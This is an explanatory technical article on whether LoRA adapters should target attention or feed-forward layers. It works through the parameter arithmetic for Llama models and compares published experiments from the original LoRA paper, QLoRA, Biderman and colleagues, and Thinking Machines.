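# Attention or feed-forward layers: choosing LoRA target modules for instruction and preference tuning

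## What is being chosen when LoRA target modules are set?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning large language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example to follow instructions or write better code. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains pairs of small matrices, called adapters, alongside them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, and it has since become the standard way to adapt a large model on modest hardware.

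Before training starts, the user chooses which weight matrices get adapters. LoRA software calls these matrices the target modules, and the choice of them is the placement. In Hugging Face's peft library, for instance, the user lists them by name, such as "q_proj" or "up_proj". The candidates are in the model's attention layers and its feed-forward layers, which the literature also calls MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Hu and colleagues adapted only attention, while many later users adapt both. The two kinds of layer do different work and differ considerably in size, and both differences affect how to interpret experiments that compare them.

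### Inside one transformer block

Many placement experiments use Llama-style models, named after Meta's family of openly released language models. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token's position. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors in turn. Every block has an attention layer followed by an MLP, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes the sequence in simplified form as

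$$U = H + \text{Attention}(H), \qquad H' = U + \text{MLP}(U),$$

where $H$ holds the vectors that enter the block and $H'$ the vectors that leave it. Both layers add their output to what came in, so earlier information persists unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions using four weight matrices: the query, key, value and output projections (q, k, v and o). The layer multiplies each position's vector by the first three to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The layer uses those weights to average the values, multiplies the average by the output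 matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

The query and key matrices determine which positions an attention head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues show that these two computations are separate. An adapter on the query matrix alone can make a head attend to other positions, but it cannot change what the head would copy from any given position.

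The MLP transforms each position separately. In a Llama-style model it has three matrices, gate, up and down, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) combines in the usual formula:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right].$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices each expand the vector to a greater width, the product lets one result scale the other, and the down matrix returns it to the original width. No other position appears in the formula. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, also applied its feed-forward network "to each position separately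 and identically", but that network had only two matrices and no gate.

This division of labour holds within a single layer but is less clear across the whole stack. If an adapter changes the MLP in block 5, the vectors entering block 6 change, so the frozen query and key matrices there compute different scores and attention may shift to other positions. An MLP-only adapter can therefore alter what the model attends to without changing the attention matrices. Likewise, adapting the attention matrices changes the input to every later MLP.

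### The low-rank update

Take one frozen matrix $W$ that maps $d_{in}$ numbers to $d_{out}$ numbers. LoRA uses in its place

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The number $r$ is the rank, and most LoRA papers set it between 8 and 64, according to Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands those to the full output width. The update can therefore respond to at most $r$ directions in the input and write to at most $r$ directions in the output, however large $W$ is.

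Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. If both matrices were zero, training would update neither matrix, because the gradient for $B$ depends on $A$ and the gradient for $A$ depends on $B$. With zeros only in $B$, the first training step changes $B$ alone, and $A$ starts to change once $B$ is non-zero.

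LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $r$ is the rank. Dividing by $r$ reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published online by the AI company Thinking Machines, fixes $\alpha$ at 32, so the multiplier shrinks as the rank grows. Biderman and colleagues set $\alpha = 2r$, which keeps the multiplier at 2. When a comparison gives two placements different ranks, it is worth checking how $\alpha$ was set, because a fixed $\alpha$ also gives them different multipliers.

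LoRA is usually compared with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight of the model and needs a lot of memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters, or about 128 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion. LoRA avoids most of the overhead because the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running statistics only for the parameters being trained. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ and run the model at its original speed, whichever modules LoRA was applied to.

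Hu and colleagues also point out that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises, provided that the adapters cover all the weight matrices. Placement is therefore a separate restriction from rank. An attention-only adapter leaves every MLP weight frozen, so no increase in rank will make it equivalent to full fine-tuning.

### How many parameters each placement gets

$A$ has $r \times d_{in}$ entries and $B$ has $r \times d_{out}$, so an adapter adds $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ trainable parameters to each target matrix, which has $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ frozen parameters. At rank 16, the adapter for a square matrix of width 4,096 has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

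The cost follows the sum of a matrix's two dimensions, and so the placements differ in size even when the user gives them the same rank. Llama-3.1-8B, which Thinking Machines used, makes a convenient worked case. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a model width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, 32 query heads, and 8 key/value heads. Each head is 128 numbers wide (4,096 divided by 32). Keys and values thus have a total width of 8 × 128 = 1,024, and the k and v matrices are a quarter the size of q and o. In one layer:

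| Matrix | Input → output width | Frozen weights | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8M | 8,192 |
| k | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2M | 5,120 |
| v | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2M | 5,120 |
| o | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8M | 8,192 |
| All attention | | 41.9M | 26,624 |
| gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
| down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58.7M | 18,432 |
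| All MLP | | 176.2M | 55,296 |

Over 32 layers, each unit of rank adds 0.85 million parameters for attention-only placement (adapters on q, k, v and o) and 1.77 million for MLP-only placement (adapters on gate, up and down). All-linear placement covers all seven matrices and adds 2.62 million. At rank 16, the totals are 13.6, 28.3 and 41.9 million, respectively.

So running attention-only and MLP-only at the same rank gives the MLP adapter 2.08 times as many parameters. If MLP-only then scores higher, the reason may be either its location or its larger size. Giving the MLP adapter about half the rank of the attention adapter separates the two explanations. Thinking Machines matched parameter counts this way, with attention-only at rank 256 and MLP-only at rank 128, and attention-only still did worse.

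The company's published counts for that pair are 0.25 and 0.24 billion, slightly above the 0.22 and 0.23 billion that the table here implies. An adapter on the model's output matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, would be about the right size to explain the difference, but this is a guess because the post doesn't mention one. The pair is closely matched in size by either set of counts.

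The factor of two depends on the architecture. The other two Llama 3 sizes have similar ratios, about 2.2 for the 70B model and 2.1 for the 405B. But Hu and colleagues worked with GPT-3, an older design in which k and v are full-sized and the MLP has two matrices, each four times as wide on one side as on the other. The same arithmetic gives a ratio of only 1.25 for that design, so equal rank was a much fairer basis for comparison in GPT-3 than it is in Llama 3.

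The split between attention and MLP is far more uneven for frozen weights than for adapter parameters. The MLP holds 176.2 million of the 218.1 million weights in the block's seven matrices, about 81%. This alone might suggest that MLP adapters matter more, since they modify most of the network. It also means that placements with equal adapter parameter counts can differ in adapter size relative to the weights they modify. In the Thinking Machines pair, the attention adapters are about 16% the size of the frozen weights they modify, and the MLP adapters about 4%. Attention-only performed worse despite having about four times as many adapter parameters per frozen weight, so a shortage of adapter parameters is an unlikely explanation.

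### What the adapters train on

LoRA determines which parameters can change during training, and the data and loss function determine how they change. Most experiments on LoRA placement use the data and loss function of either instruction tuning or preference tuning.

Instruction tuning is supervised training on prompts paired with good responses. To build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

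Preference tuning uses judgements of which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank several outputs for the same prompt and trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with high predicted reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a loss that applies directly to pairs of responses. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it is

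$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it (normally the instruction-tuned model from which training starts), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. If LoRA's frozen weights are the reference model, both fractions equal one at the start of training because $B$ is initially zero, so every pair starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

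Developers often use the two kinds of tuning in sequence. Meta put Llama 3 through several rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

### What placement experiments can answer

Researchers compare placements to find out which one most improves performance on the task being trained. Biderman and colleagues measured this for code with HumanEval, 164 Python problems whose solutions must pass unit tests, and for mathematics with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

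They may also want to know which placement causes the least forgetting. A model that gets better at code can lose other abilities, and the placement that scores best on HumanEval may not be the one that best preserves them. In their comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, Biderman and colleagues measured this loss by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

Benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about which weights hold the change that tuning makes. Biderman and colleagues found that most of the gain from all-linear placement came from the MLP adapters, and took this as "potential evidence" that learning under LoRA happens mainly in the MLP blocks, at least on their datasets. But an adapter can only change the weights the experimenter assigned to it. A high score for MLP-only placement shows that the MLP weights can hold the change. It doesn't show where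 full fine-tuning would have made the change.

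## Why did the first recipe adapt only attention, and what did QLoRA change?

When Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, they put adapters on the attention projections and froze every MLP "for simplicity and parameter-efficiency". They left the MLP to future work and reported no experiment with an adapter on a feed-forward matrix. Attention-only placement therefore began as a way to keep the study small. Many people copied this default, but it was not based on any published result against adapting the MLP.

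Adapter tuning, an older method that the LoRA paper used as a baseline, inserts small extra networks between a model's existing layers. Its users normally put one after the attention layer and another after the MLP in every block, so LoRA also departed from earlier practice by adapting only attention.

In an earlier draft, Hu and colleagues justified this by claiming that adapting the MLP would take four times as many trainable parameters at the same rank. That looks too high, because at equal rank an adapter on one of GPT-3's MLP matrices has only 2.5 times as many parameters as an adapter on one of its attention matrices. The figure may have come from the frozen matrices, whose sizes do differ by a factor of four. The later version drops the figure and keeps only the general reason.

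The default also seemed to work. In the same draft, query and value adapters with 37.7 million parameters scored 73.8% on WikiSQL and 91.7% on MultiNLI, while full fine-tuning of GPT-3 scored 73.0% and 89.5%. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query that answers a question in English. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Because attention adapters already scored higher than full fine-tuning, there was little reason to try anything else. But both tasks are much narrower than tuning a general assistant, and Biderman and colleagues later called classification tasks such as MultiNLI "quite trivial" for modern models with billions of parameters. These results therefore don't show that attention adapters would match full fine-tuning on harder tasks.

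### One budget, seven placements

Within attention, Hu and colleagues did compare placements, and they did it carefully. They gave each one the same budget of about 18 million parameters on GPT-3 175B, spread over all 96 layers. That pays for rank 8 on one type of matrix, rank 4 on two types, or rank 2 on all four. These are the validation accuracies:

| Adapted matrices | Rank | WikiSQL (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
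|---|---|---|---|
| q | 8 | 70.4 | 91.0 |
| k | 8 | 70.0 | 90.8 |
| v | 8 | 73.0 | 91.0 |
| o | 8 | 73.2 | 91.3 |
| q, k | 4 | 71.4 | 91.3 |
| q, v | 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| q, k, v, o | 2 | 73.7 | 91.7 |

Repeated runs with different random seeds varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

Hu and colleagues concluded that adapting more matrices at a low rank is better than adapting a single type at a higher one. Moving half of the query adapter's parameters to the value matrix raised WikiSQL accuracy by 3.3 points. Halving the ranks again to cover all four attention matrices left WikiSQL accuracy unchanged and raised MultiNLI accuracy by 0.4 points, about four standard deviations. Although these results slightly favored adapting all four, Hu and colleagues named query and value the best combination overall, and that pair became the standard recipe.

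The number of matrices doesn't explain all the results in the table. On WikiSQL, adapting query and key together scored 71.4%, below the value matrix alone (73.0%) and the output matrix alone (73.2%). Every placement that included the value or output matrix reached at least 73%, and no other placement exceeded 71.4%. Query and key adapters can't change what a head copies, so writing SQL may depend more on the copied content, but this is a guess, and MultiNLI shows no such split.

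A second experiment varied the rank. With adapters on query and value, accuracy barely changed between rank 1 and rank 64, from 73.4% to 73.5% on WikiSQL and from 91.3% to 91.4% on MultiNLI. On WikiSQL at least, raising the rank did not make up for a poor placement. An adapter on the query matrix alone reached only 70.0% at rank 64, 3.4 points below the rank-1 pair on query and value, even though it had 32 times as many parameters.

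If spreading a parameter budget across attention helps, spreading it into the MLP might help too, but Hu and colleagues had no data on that. They warned that a very small rank would not suffice for every task, giving the example of a task in a language absent from pretraining. In their conclusion, they wrote that they chose matrices mostly by "heuristics" and asked whether there were more principled ways.

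### A bug in the feed-forward code

Other researchers soon questioned such inherited choices. Four months after the LoRA paper, He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, took several of these fine-tuning methods apart and recombined the pieces. They tested the combinations on translation, summarization, language understanding and text classification. Some trained fewer parameters than the earlier methods and performed better, with results comparable to full fine-tuning on all four tasks. A small parameter budget was therefore not enough reason to leave a design choice untested.

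*A Note on LoRA* (Fomenko, Yu and colleagues, 2024) revealed three years later that the Microsoft team had tried adapting the MLP. The note, written mostly by original LoRA author Weizhu Chen, reviews several years of using the method in production. In the team's recollection, LoRA gave inconsistent results on feed-forward layers in early work, which made them less interested in pursuing those layers. Several months after publishing the LoRA paper, they found a bug in their feed-forward implementation. Once they had fixed it, extensive experiments showed that MLP adapters could be effective and often complemented attention adapters.

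A software error may have been part of the reason for the attention-only default. The retrospective contains no new experiments or scores, so readers can't tell how large the bug's effect was or how much the MLP adapters gained afterwards. But its account leaves no reason to assume that the inventors had privately tested the MLP and found that adapting it worked poorly.

Fomenko and colleagues write that adapters on all matrices give the best training results in most cases. They still advise users to begin with attention, then add the embedding matrices (which turn tokens into vectors), then add the MLP, and finally adapt everything and raise the rank until performance is good enough. Their two main reasons are that attention-only training was the most stable in their experience, with the lowest risk of divergence, and that MLP adapters take additional memory. However, attention-only training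 often needed several passes through the data.

Microsoft's use of LoRA helps explain the memory concern. The team ran services in which one copy of a base model could serve thousands or even hundreds of thousands of adapters, loaded separately and never merged into the base weights. Hu and colleagues reported that a rank-4 query and value adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes. Adding the two MLP matrices at the same rank would bring it to roughly 120. Beside a 350-gigabyte model, the difference is trivial for someone training a single adapter, but over 100,000 customers it comes to more than 8 terabytes.

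Even so, Fomenko and colleagues agree with the lesson of the 2021 table. They suggest adapting as many types of matrix as memory allows before raising the rank.

### QLoRA's comparison with full fine-tuning

The result that changed common practice came from *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), a project to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Fine-tuning a model of that size ordinarily takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory. QLoRA stores the frozen base weights at 4 bits each and trains LoRA adapters at 16 bits. To use a base matrix, the software converts it back to 16 bits, multiplies it by the input, and adds the adapter's output. Gradients flow through the frozen weights to the adapters.

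Storing weights at 4 bits loses precision, so Dettmers and colleagues had to show that QLoRA still matched ordinary full fine-tuning. But with adapters only on the query and value projections, which they call the standard practice, they could not match it on large base models.

QLoRA tested LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's first family of openly released models, on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and responses generated with an OpenAI model. Outputs were scored by RougeL, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. Each configuration was trained with several random seeds, and the paper plots every run.

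QLoRA also improved the full fine-tuning baseline. The published settings for Alpaca were poorly tuned, so the paper searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00005 and batch sizes from 8 to 128. This made the comparison harder for LoRA. Against the original settings, adapting only attention might have looked good enough.

Only adapters on all the linear layers in the transformer blocks matched the stronger baseline. Dettmers and colleagues described the critical setting as "how many LoRA adapters are used in total", which is about how much of the model the adapters cover. They didn't claim that the MLP matters more than attention, although people often cite the paper for that.

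QLoRA's appendix lists a wider search, with adapters on key and query, all attention layers, all feed-forward layers, the output layers of both, or every layer. The search combined these placements with ranks of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 and three levels of dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter's input during training. But QLoRA has no table of scores for each placement. It reports that the narrow standard placement fell short and that full coverage closed the gap, but not how attention-only adapters compared with feed-forward-only ones.

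The QLoRA paper's main text gives the weak placement as query and value, but its appendix lists "key+query". This may be a slip, but the two are not equivalent. In Hu and colleagues' WikiSQL results, query and key scored 2.3 points below query and value at equal size. If Dettmers and colleagues really trained query and key, they tested a weaker recipe than the one people were using, and its failure would be less surprising.

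RougeL is a limited measure too. A good answer can score badly if its wording differs from the reference answer, and the reference answers came from a model. Elsewhere in the same paper, two 7B models rank differently depending on the test. The one trained on FLAN v2, a large collection of academic tasks, scored 44.5% on the multiple-choice exam MLMU, while the one trained on human-written conversations scored 36.6%. When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, the first model got 44.8% of ChatGPT's score and the second got 87.0%. Dettmers and colleagues report the placement comparison only in RougeL, so it is hard to know whether the narrow adapter would have produced a noticeably worse chatbot.

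The broader claim, that LoRA can match full fine-tuning, had more support. On GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, LoRA scored 88.8% with the RoBERTa-large model and full fine-tuning 88.6%. On Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions, the two were close for versions of Google's T5 model up to 3 billion parameters. At 11 billion, LoRA scored 60.7 and full fine-tuning 62.0, though QLoRA did not replicate the full fine-tuning score. For LLaMA models from 13 to 65 billion parameters, QLoRA compared 4-bit with 16-bit LoRA and had no fully fine-tuned baseline. These results show that LoRA with good settings does well, but they don't compare adapter placements. The evidence that all-linear coverage is *necessary* therefore comes from one 7B model and one dataset.

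That changed where people placed adapters. Dettmers and colleagues put them on every linear layer in their Guanaco chatbots, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and within about a year Biderman and colleagues described placing them on all modules as best practice.

### Why extra adapters cost so little

Hu and colleagues had treated the number of adapter parameters as a cost worth keeping down. Dettmers and colleagues pointed out that, during training, most of the memory goes elsewhere. They gave a breakdown for LLaMA-7B on FLAN v2, training on one sequence at a time with adapters about 0.2% the size of the model:

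| Item in memory | Megabytes |
|---|---|
| Base model at 4 bits | 5,048 |
| Input gradients for the adapters | 567 |
| The same with gradient checkpointing | 18 |
| Adapter parameters | 26 |

Input gradients are intermediate values used to compute how each adapter should change. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. With checkpointing, the input gradients take 18 megabytes per sequence, so in a batch of two sequences they use more memory than the adapters.

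Going from query and value to all-linear placement makes the adapters roughly five times as large. Their parameters would grow from 26 to 130 megabytes, an increase of about 2% of the base model's size. Adam, the optimizer used here, also keeps two running statistics for every trainable parameter, and at 32-bit precision these take four times as much memory as the 16-bit parameters. Parameters and statistics together would take about 650 megabytes, which is not negligible on a small GPU but is still far less than the 5 gigabytes of frozen weights.

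Quantization shrinks the base model but not the adapters, so the adapters take up a larger share of memory. At 16 bits, the same base model would take well over twice the space, and the adapters' already small share would be even smaller, so the argument also holds for ordinary LoRA. It weakens only when someone has to store or serve many adapters at once, as Microsoft did.

### Coverage, size or the MLP?

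All-linear placement differs from query and value in several respects at once. In LLaMA-7B, the model is 4,096 numbers wide, the MLP is 11,008 wide, and all four attention matrices are square. The adapter sizes work out as follows:

| Placement | Adapted matrices per block | Of these, in the MLP | Parameters at rank 8 | Parameters at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q and v | 2 | 0 | 4.2M | 33.6M |
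| All attention | 4 | 0 | 8.4M | 67.1M |
| MLP-only | 3 | 3 | 11.6M | 92.8M |
| All-linear | 7 | 3 | 20.0M | 159.9M |

At equal rank, a user who switches from the first row to the last adapts 3.5 times as many matrices and trains 4.8 times as many parameters. The switch also makes the MLP and the key and output projections trainable. An improvement could come from any of these changes. Even adding the output projection alone might help, since it was the best single matrix in Hu and colleagues' table.

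Dettmers and colleagues had evidence on whether adapter size mattered. With adapters on all layers, they found rank "unrelated to final performance" from 8 to 256, based on three seeds for each combination of settings. An all-linear adapter at rank 256 has 640 million parameters, 32 times as many as at rank 8. If a difference that large has no effect, a fivefold difference in size seems unlikely to explain why adapting all layers works better than adapting only query and value.

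The reasoning is suggestive but incomplete, because the rank result applies only to adapters that already cover every linear layer. Perhaps 20 million parameters are enough for Alpaca, so adding more makes no difference, while the 4.2 million in a rank-8 query and value adapter are too few. A fairer check would compare a query and value adapter at rank 64 (33.6 million parameters) with an all-linear adapter at rank 8 (20.0 million). If the query and value adapter still did worse, a shortage of parameters could not be the reason. The ranks and placements in the search would have allowed almost exactly this comparison, but QLoRA does not discuss it.

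Even that check would not separate the effect of adapting more matrices from the effect of including the MLP. Separating them requires comparing attention-only with MLP-only adaptation. If the number of adapted matrices determined performance, attention-only should do better in LLaMA, because it adapts four matrices per block and MLP-only adapts three.

Learning rate is another possible confound. Fomenko and colleagues found that LoRA needed a higher learning rate when applied to a small subset of matrices. Dettmers and colleagues searched learning rates for LoRA but don't report the best one for each placement. If they chose a rate that suited all-linear adapters and used it throughout, the query and value adapter may have been undertrained.

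### Was rank really irrelevant?

Biderman and colleagues also objected that Dettmers and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed while they changed $r$, so the multiplier $\alpha/r$ was only 1/32 as large at rank 256 as at rank 8. Each increase in rank gave the adapter more directions but also reduced the multiplier on its output, and the two effects could have cancelled.

Dettmers and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ because they regarded it as proportional to the learning rate, so searching over learning rates would cover it. This is true at the very start of training, but less so afterwards.

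Adam rescales each gradient, so the length of its steps depends mainly on the learning rate, not $\alpha$. Only $B$ moves in the first step, so doubling either the learning rate or $\alpha$ doubles the update $(\alpha/r)BA$. After that, both matrices move. Doubling the learning rate makes each move twice as far, which quadruples the part of the update that comes from their combined movement, whereas doubling $\alpha$ only doubles it. A learning rate high enough to make up for a very small multiplier $\alpha/r$ may therefore make training unstable.

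Biderman and colleagues trained rank-256 adapters on Magicoder, a dataset of programming questions and answers, with several combinations of $\alpha$ and learning rate. An $\alpha$ of 512, twice the rank, did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. High learning rates did not make up for a smaller $\alpha$, and often led to instability and worse results.

Once $\alpha$ was set to twice the rank, rank mattered a great deal for code. With all-linear adapters, the share of HumanEval problems solved after four passes through the data rose from 35.8% at rank 16 to 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. Following Dettmers and colleagues' advice to ignore rank would have hurt performance here.

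But $\alpha$ probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the two groups also trained on very different data. For mathematics, Biderman and colleagues found that rank 64 came close to rank 256, with best scores of 62.4% and 63.4% on GSM8K. On the Tülu-v2 mix, which combines conversations with many other kinds of task, even low ranks could match full fine-tuning in chat quality, mathematics and MMLU. Alpaca is much more like that mix than like programming data, so rank may have made little difference on Alpaca whatever the value of $\alpha$. Biderman and colleagues think that differences in data and evaluation probably explain some of the disagreement.

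The same doubt applies to Hu and colleagues' finding that performance did not change much with rank. In their earlier draft, they describe a multiplier of $1/r$, which also shrinks as the rank grows. However, they did tune the learning rate for each combination of method and dataset.

At any given rank, a fixed $\alpha$ gives every placement the same multiplier, so the objection doesn't change the basic observation that, on Alpaca, adapters on query and value fell short and all-linear adapters did not. It does undermine the argument that parameter count could not have been the cause, since that argument relied on rank making no difference. The fixed $\alpha$ also means that a high-rank attention adapter, the obvious alternative to all-linear placement, would have run with its output scaled down. A fair comparison needs attention and MLP adapters of about the same size, each with its own well-chosen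 learning rate, and later experiments came much closer to this.

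## Do feed-forward adapters still win at equal size and with tuned learning rates?

Biderman and colleagues (2024) and Thinking Machines (2025) later compared attention-only and MLP-only adapters directly, and both found that the MLP adapters learned more. But they controlled for different things, and neither experiment is conclusive on its own.

### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Magicoder with adapters on the attention projections, the MLP projections, or both, and scored the results on HumanEval. The current version of their paper covers ranks 16, 64 and 256, with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank. Attention-only adapters scored lowest, while MLP-only adapters achieved most of the gain from adapting both.

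However, the MLP adapter had about 1.4 times as many parameters at equal rank, since Llama-2-7B has the same dimensions as the first LLaMA-7B. The MLP adapter may have won because it was bigger.

An earlier draft of the same paper gets around this objection, apparently by accident. In that draft, "MLP" meant only the up and down matrices, and the gate matrix stayed frozen in every LoRA run. Without the gate, the MLP adapter is about 8% *smaller* than the attention adapter. The sizes work out as follows:

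| Rank | Attention (q, k, v, o) | MLP in the earlier draft (up, down) | MLP with the gate included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.8M | 15.5M | 23.2M |
| 64 | 67.1M | not tested | 92.8M |
| 256 | 268.4M | 247.5M | 371.2M |

In the draft, all-linear adapters still came first, MLP-only second and attention-only third. The order was the same for code, tested on HumanEval, and for mathematics, with training on MetaMathQA and testing on GSM8K. Some runs made up to 16 passes through the data. Changing the target modules mattered more than raising the rank from 16 to 256. Size can't explain why MLP-only beat attention-only here, since the attention adapter had slightly more parameters.

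The learning rate might explain some of the feed-forward advantage. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate with all-linear adapters at rank 64, then used that rate to compare placements. LoRA was very sensitive to this setting. Scores rose with the learning rate until training diverged, and no other rate they tried came within 10% of the best score on either code or mathematics. If attention-only adapters work best at a different rate, as Fomenko and colleagues' experience with small subsets of matrices suggests, using the all-linear rate could have lowered their scores considerably.

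Other settings mattered too. In the earlier draft, with $\alpha$ fixed at 32 and no adapter on the gate, the best LoRA run solved 40.7% of HumanEval problems, nine percentage points below the best run in the current version. A gap that large is a reason to be careful about comparisons in which only one placement was tuned.

### All-linear LoRA on a broad instruction mix

Magicoder covers only one skill, but most people use LoRA for something broader, so Biderman and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on the Tülu-v2 mix, which has about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science, mathematics and code. They put adapters on all seven matrices and ran their learning-rate sweep before comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning.

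They measured chat quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 two-turn questions on a ten-point scale. The base model scored 2.74. These are the scores after two, four and six epochs (full passes through the data), with GSM8K accuracy alongside:

| Method | MT-Bench, 2 / 4 / 6 epochs | GSM8K (%), 2 / 4 / 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 5.68 / 6.00 / 5.71 | 25.1 / 27.5 / 28.0 |
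| LoRA, rank 64 | 5.60 / 5.73 / 5.94 | 28.5 / 27.0 / 29.5 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.79 / 5.83 / 5.89 | 29.6 / 33.5 / 30.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5.83 / 5.84 / 5.86 | 32.4 / 29.1 / 30.3 |

On MT-Bench, every LoRA model scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning. Rank 16 was enough for chat, although MT-Bench is a noisy test with 80 questions. Rank 16 was less clearly enough for mathematics, where its best score was more than four points below the best from full fine-tuning. LoRA also needed about four epochs to reach its best results, while full fine-tuning generally needed two.

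This experiment didn't test an attention-only adapter, so it can't show that the MLP adapters were necessary, but it does show that chat tuning takes few parameters. In this model, an all-linear adapter at rank 16 has 40 million parameters, while an attention-only adapter at rank 64 would have 67 million. If the attention-only adapter had done worse on chat, a lack of parameters would have been a poor explanation.

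### A separate learning-rate sweep for each placement

Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for every experimental condition, including each adapter placement. It held the rate constant during training, with no warm-up or decay, and plotted the final loss against the rate. Readers can therefore compare each placement's lowest loss rather than results at one shared rate.

In the supervised experiments, models made a single pass through either Tulu3 or a subset of OpenThoughts3. Tulu3 is a later instruction-following dataset in the same series as the Tülu-v2 mix, and OpenThoughts3 consists of long worked reasoning.

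Instead of benchmark scores, the company measured log loss, the average over tokens in the reference responses of

$$-\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{preceding text}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Every token contributes, so the measurement is much less noisy than counting solved problems. But a lower loss does not guarantee an answer that people would prefer, and the post shows the placement losses only as curves. It gives better evidence for the order of the placements than for how much a user would notice.

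In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting only the attention layers did clearly worse than adapting only the MLP layers, and adapting both did no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. The same pattern appeared in training on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 at rank 256 and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Thinking Machines also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Each block has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of a single larger one, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The company gave every expert its own adapter, with one eighth of the nominal rank because eight experts are active at a time, to keep adapter size in proportion to the weights being adapted, as in the other layers.

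Attention-only adapters also did worse on the Qwen mixture-of-experts model. This extends the finding to another architecture but doesn't show that it holds at equal size, because adapters on every expert add up to many parameters even at low rank, and the published parameter counts cover only Llama-3.1-8B.

### Was the size match really fair?

The published counts for the matched pair, attention-only at rank 256 and MLP-only at rank 128, looked slightly too large unless the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix) had an adapter as well. In Llama-3.1-8B this matrix maps a vector of width 4,096 to scores for 128,256 tokens, so an adapter on it adds 132,352 parameters per unit of rank. The company's full list of counts allows a check:

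| Configuration | Blocks alone | With an output-matrix adapter | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, rank 256 | 218.1M | 252.0M | 0.25B |
| MLP-only, rank 128 | 226.5M | 243.4M | 0.24B |
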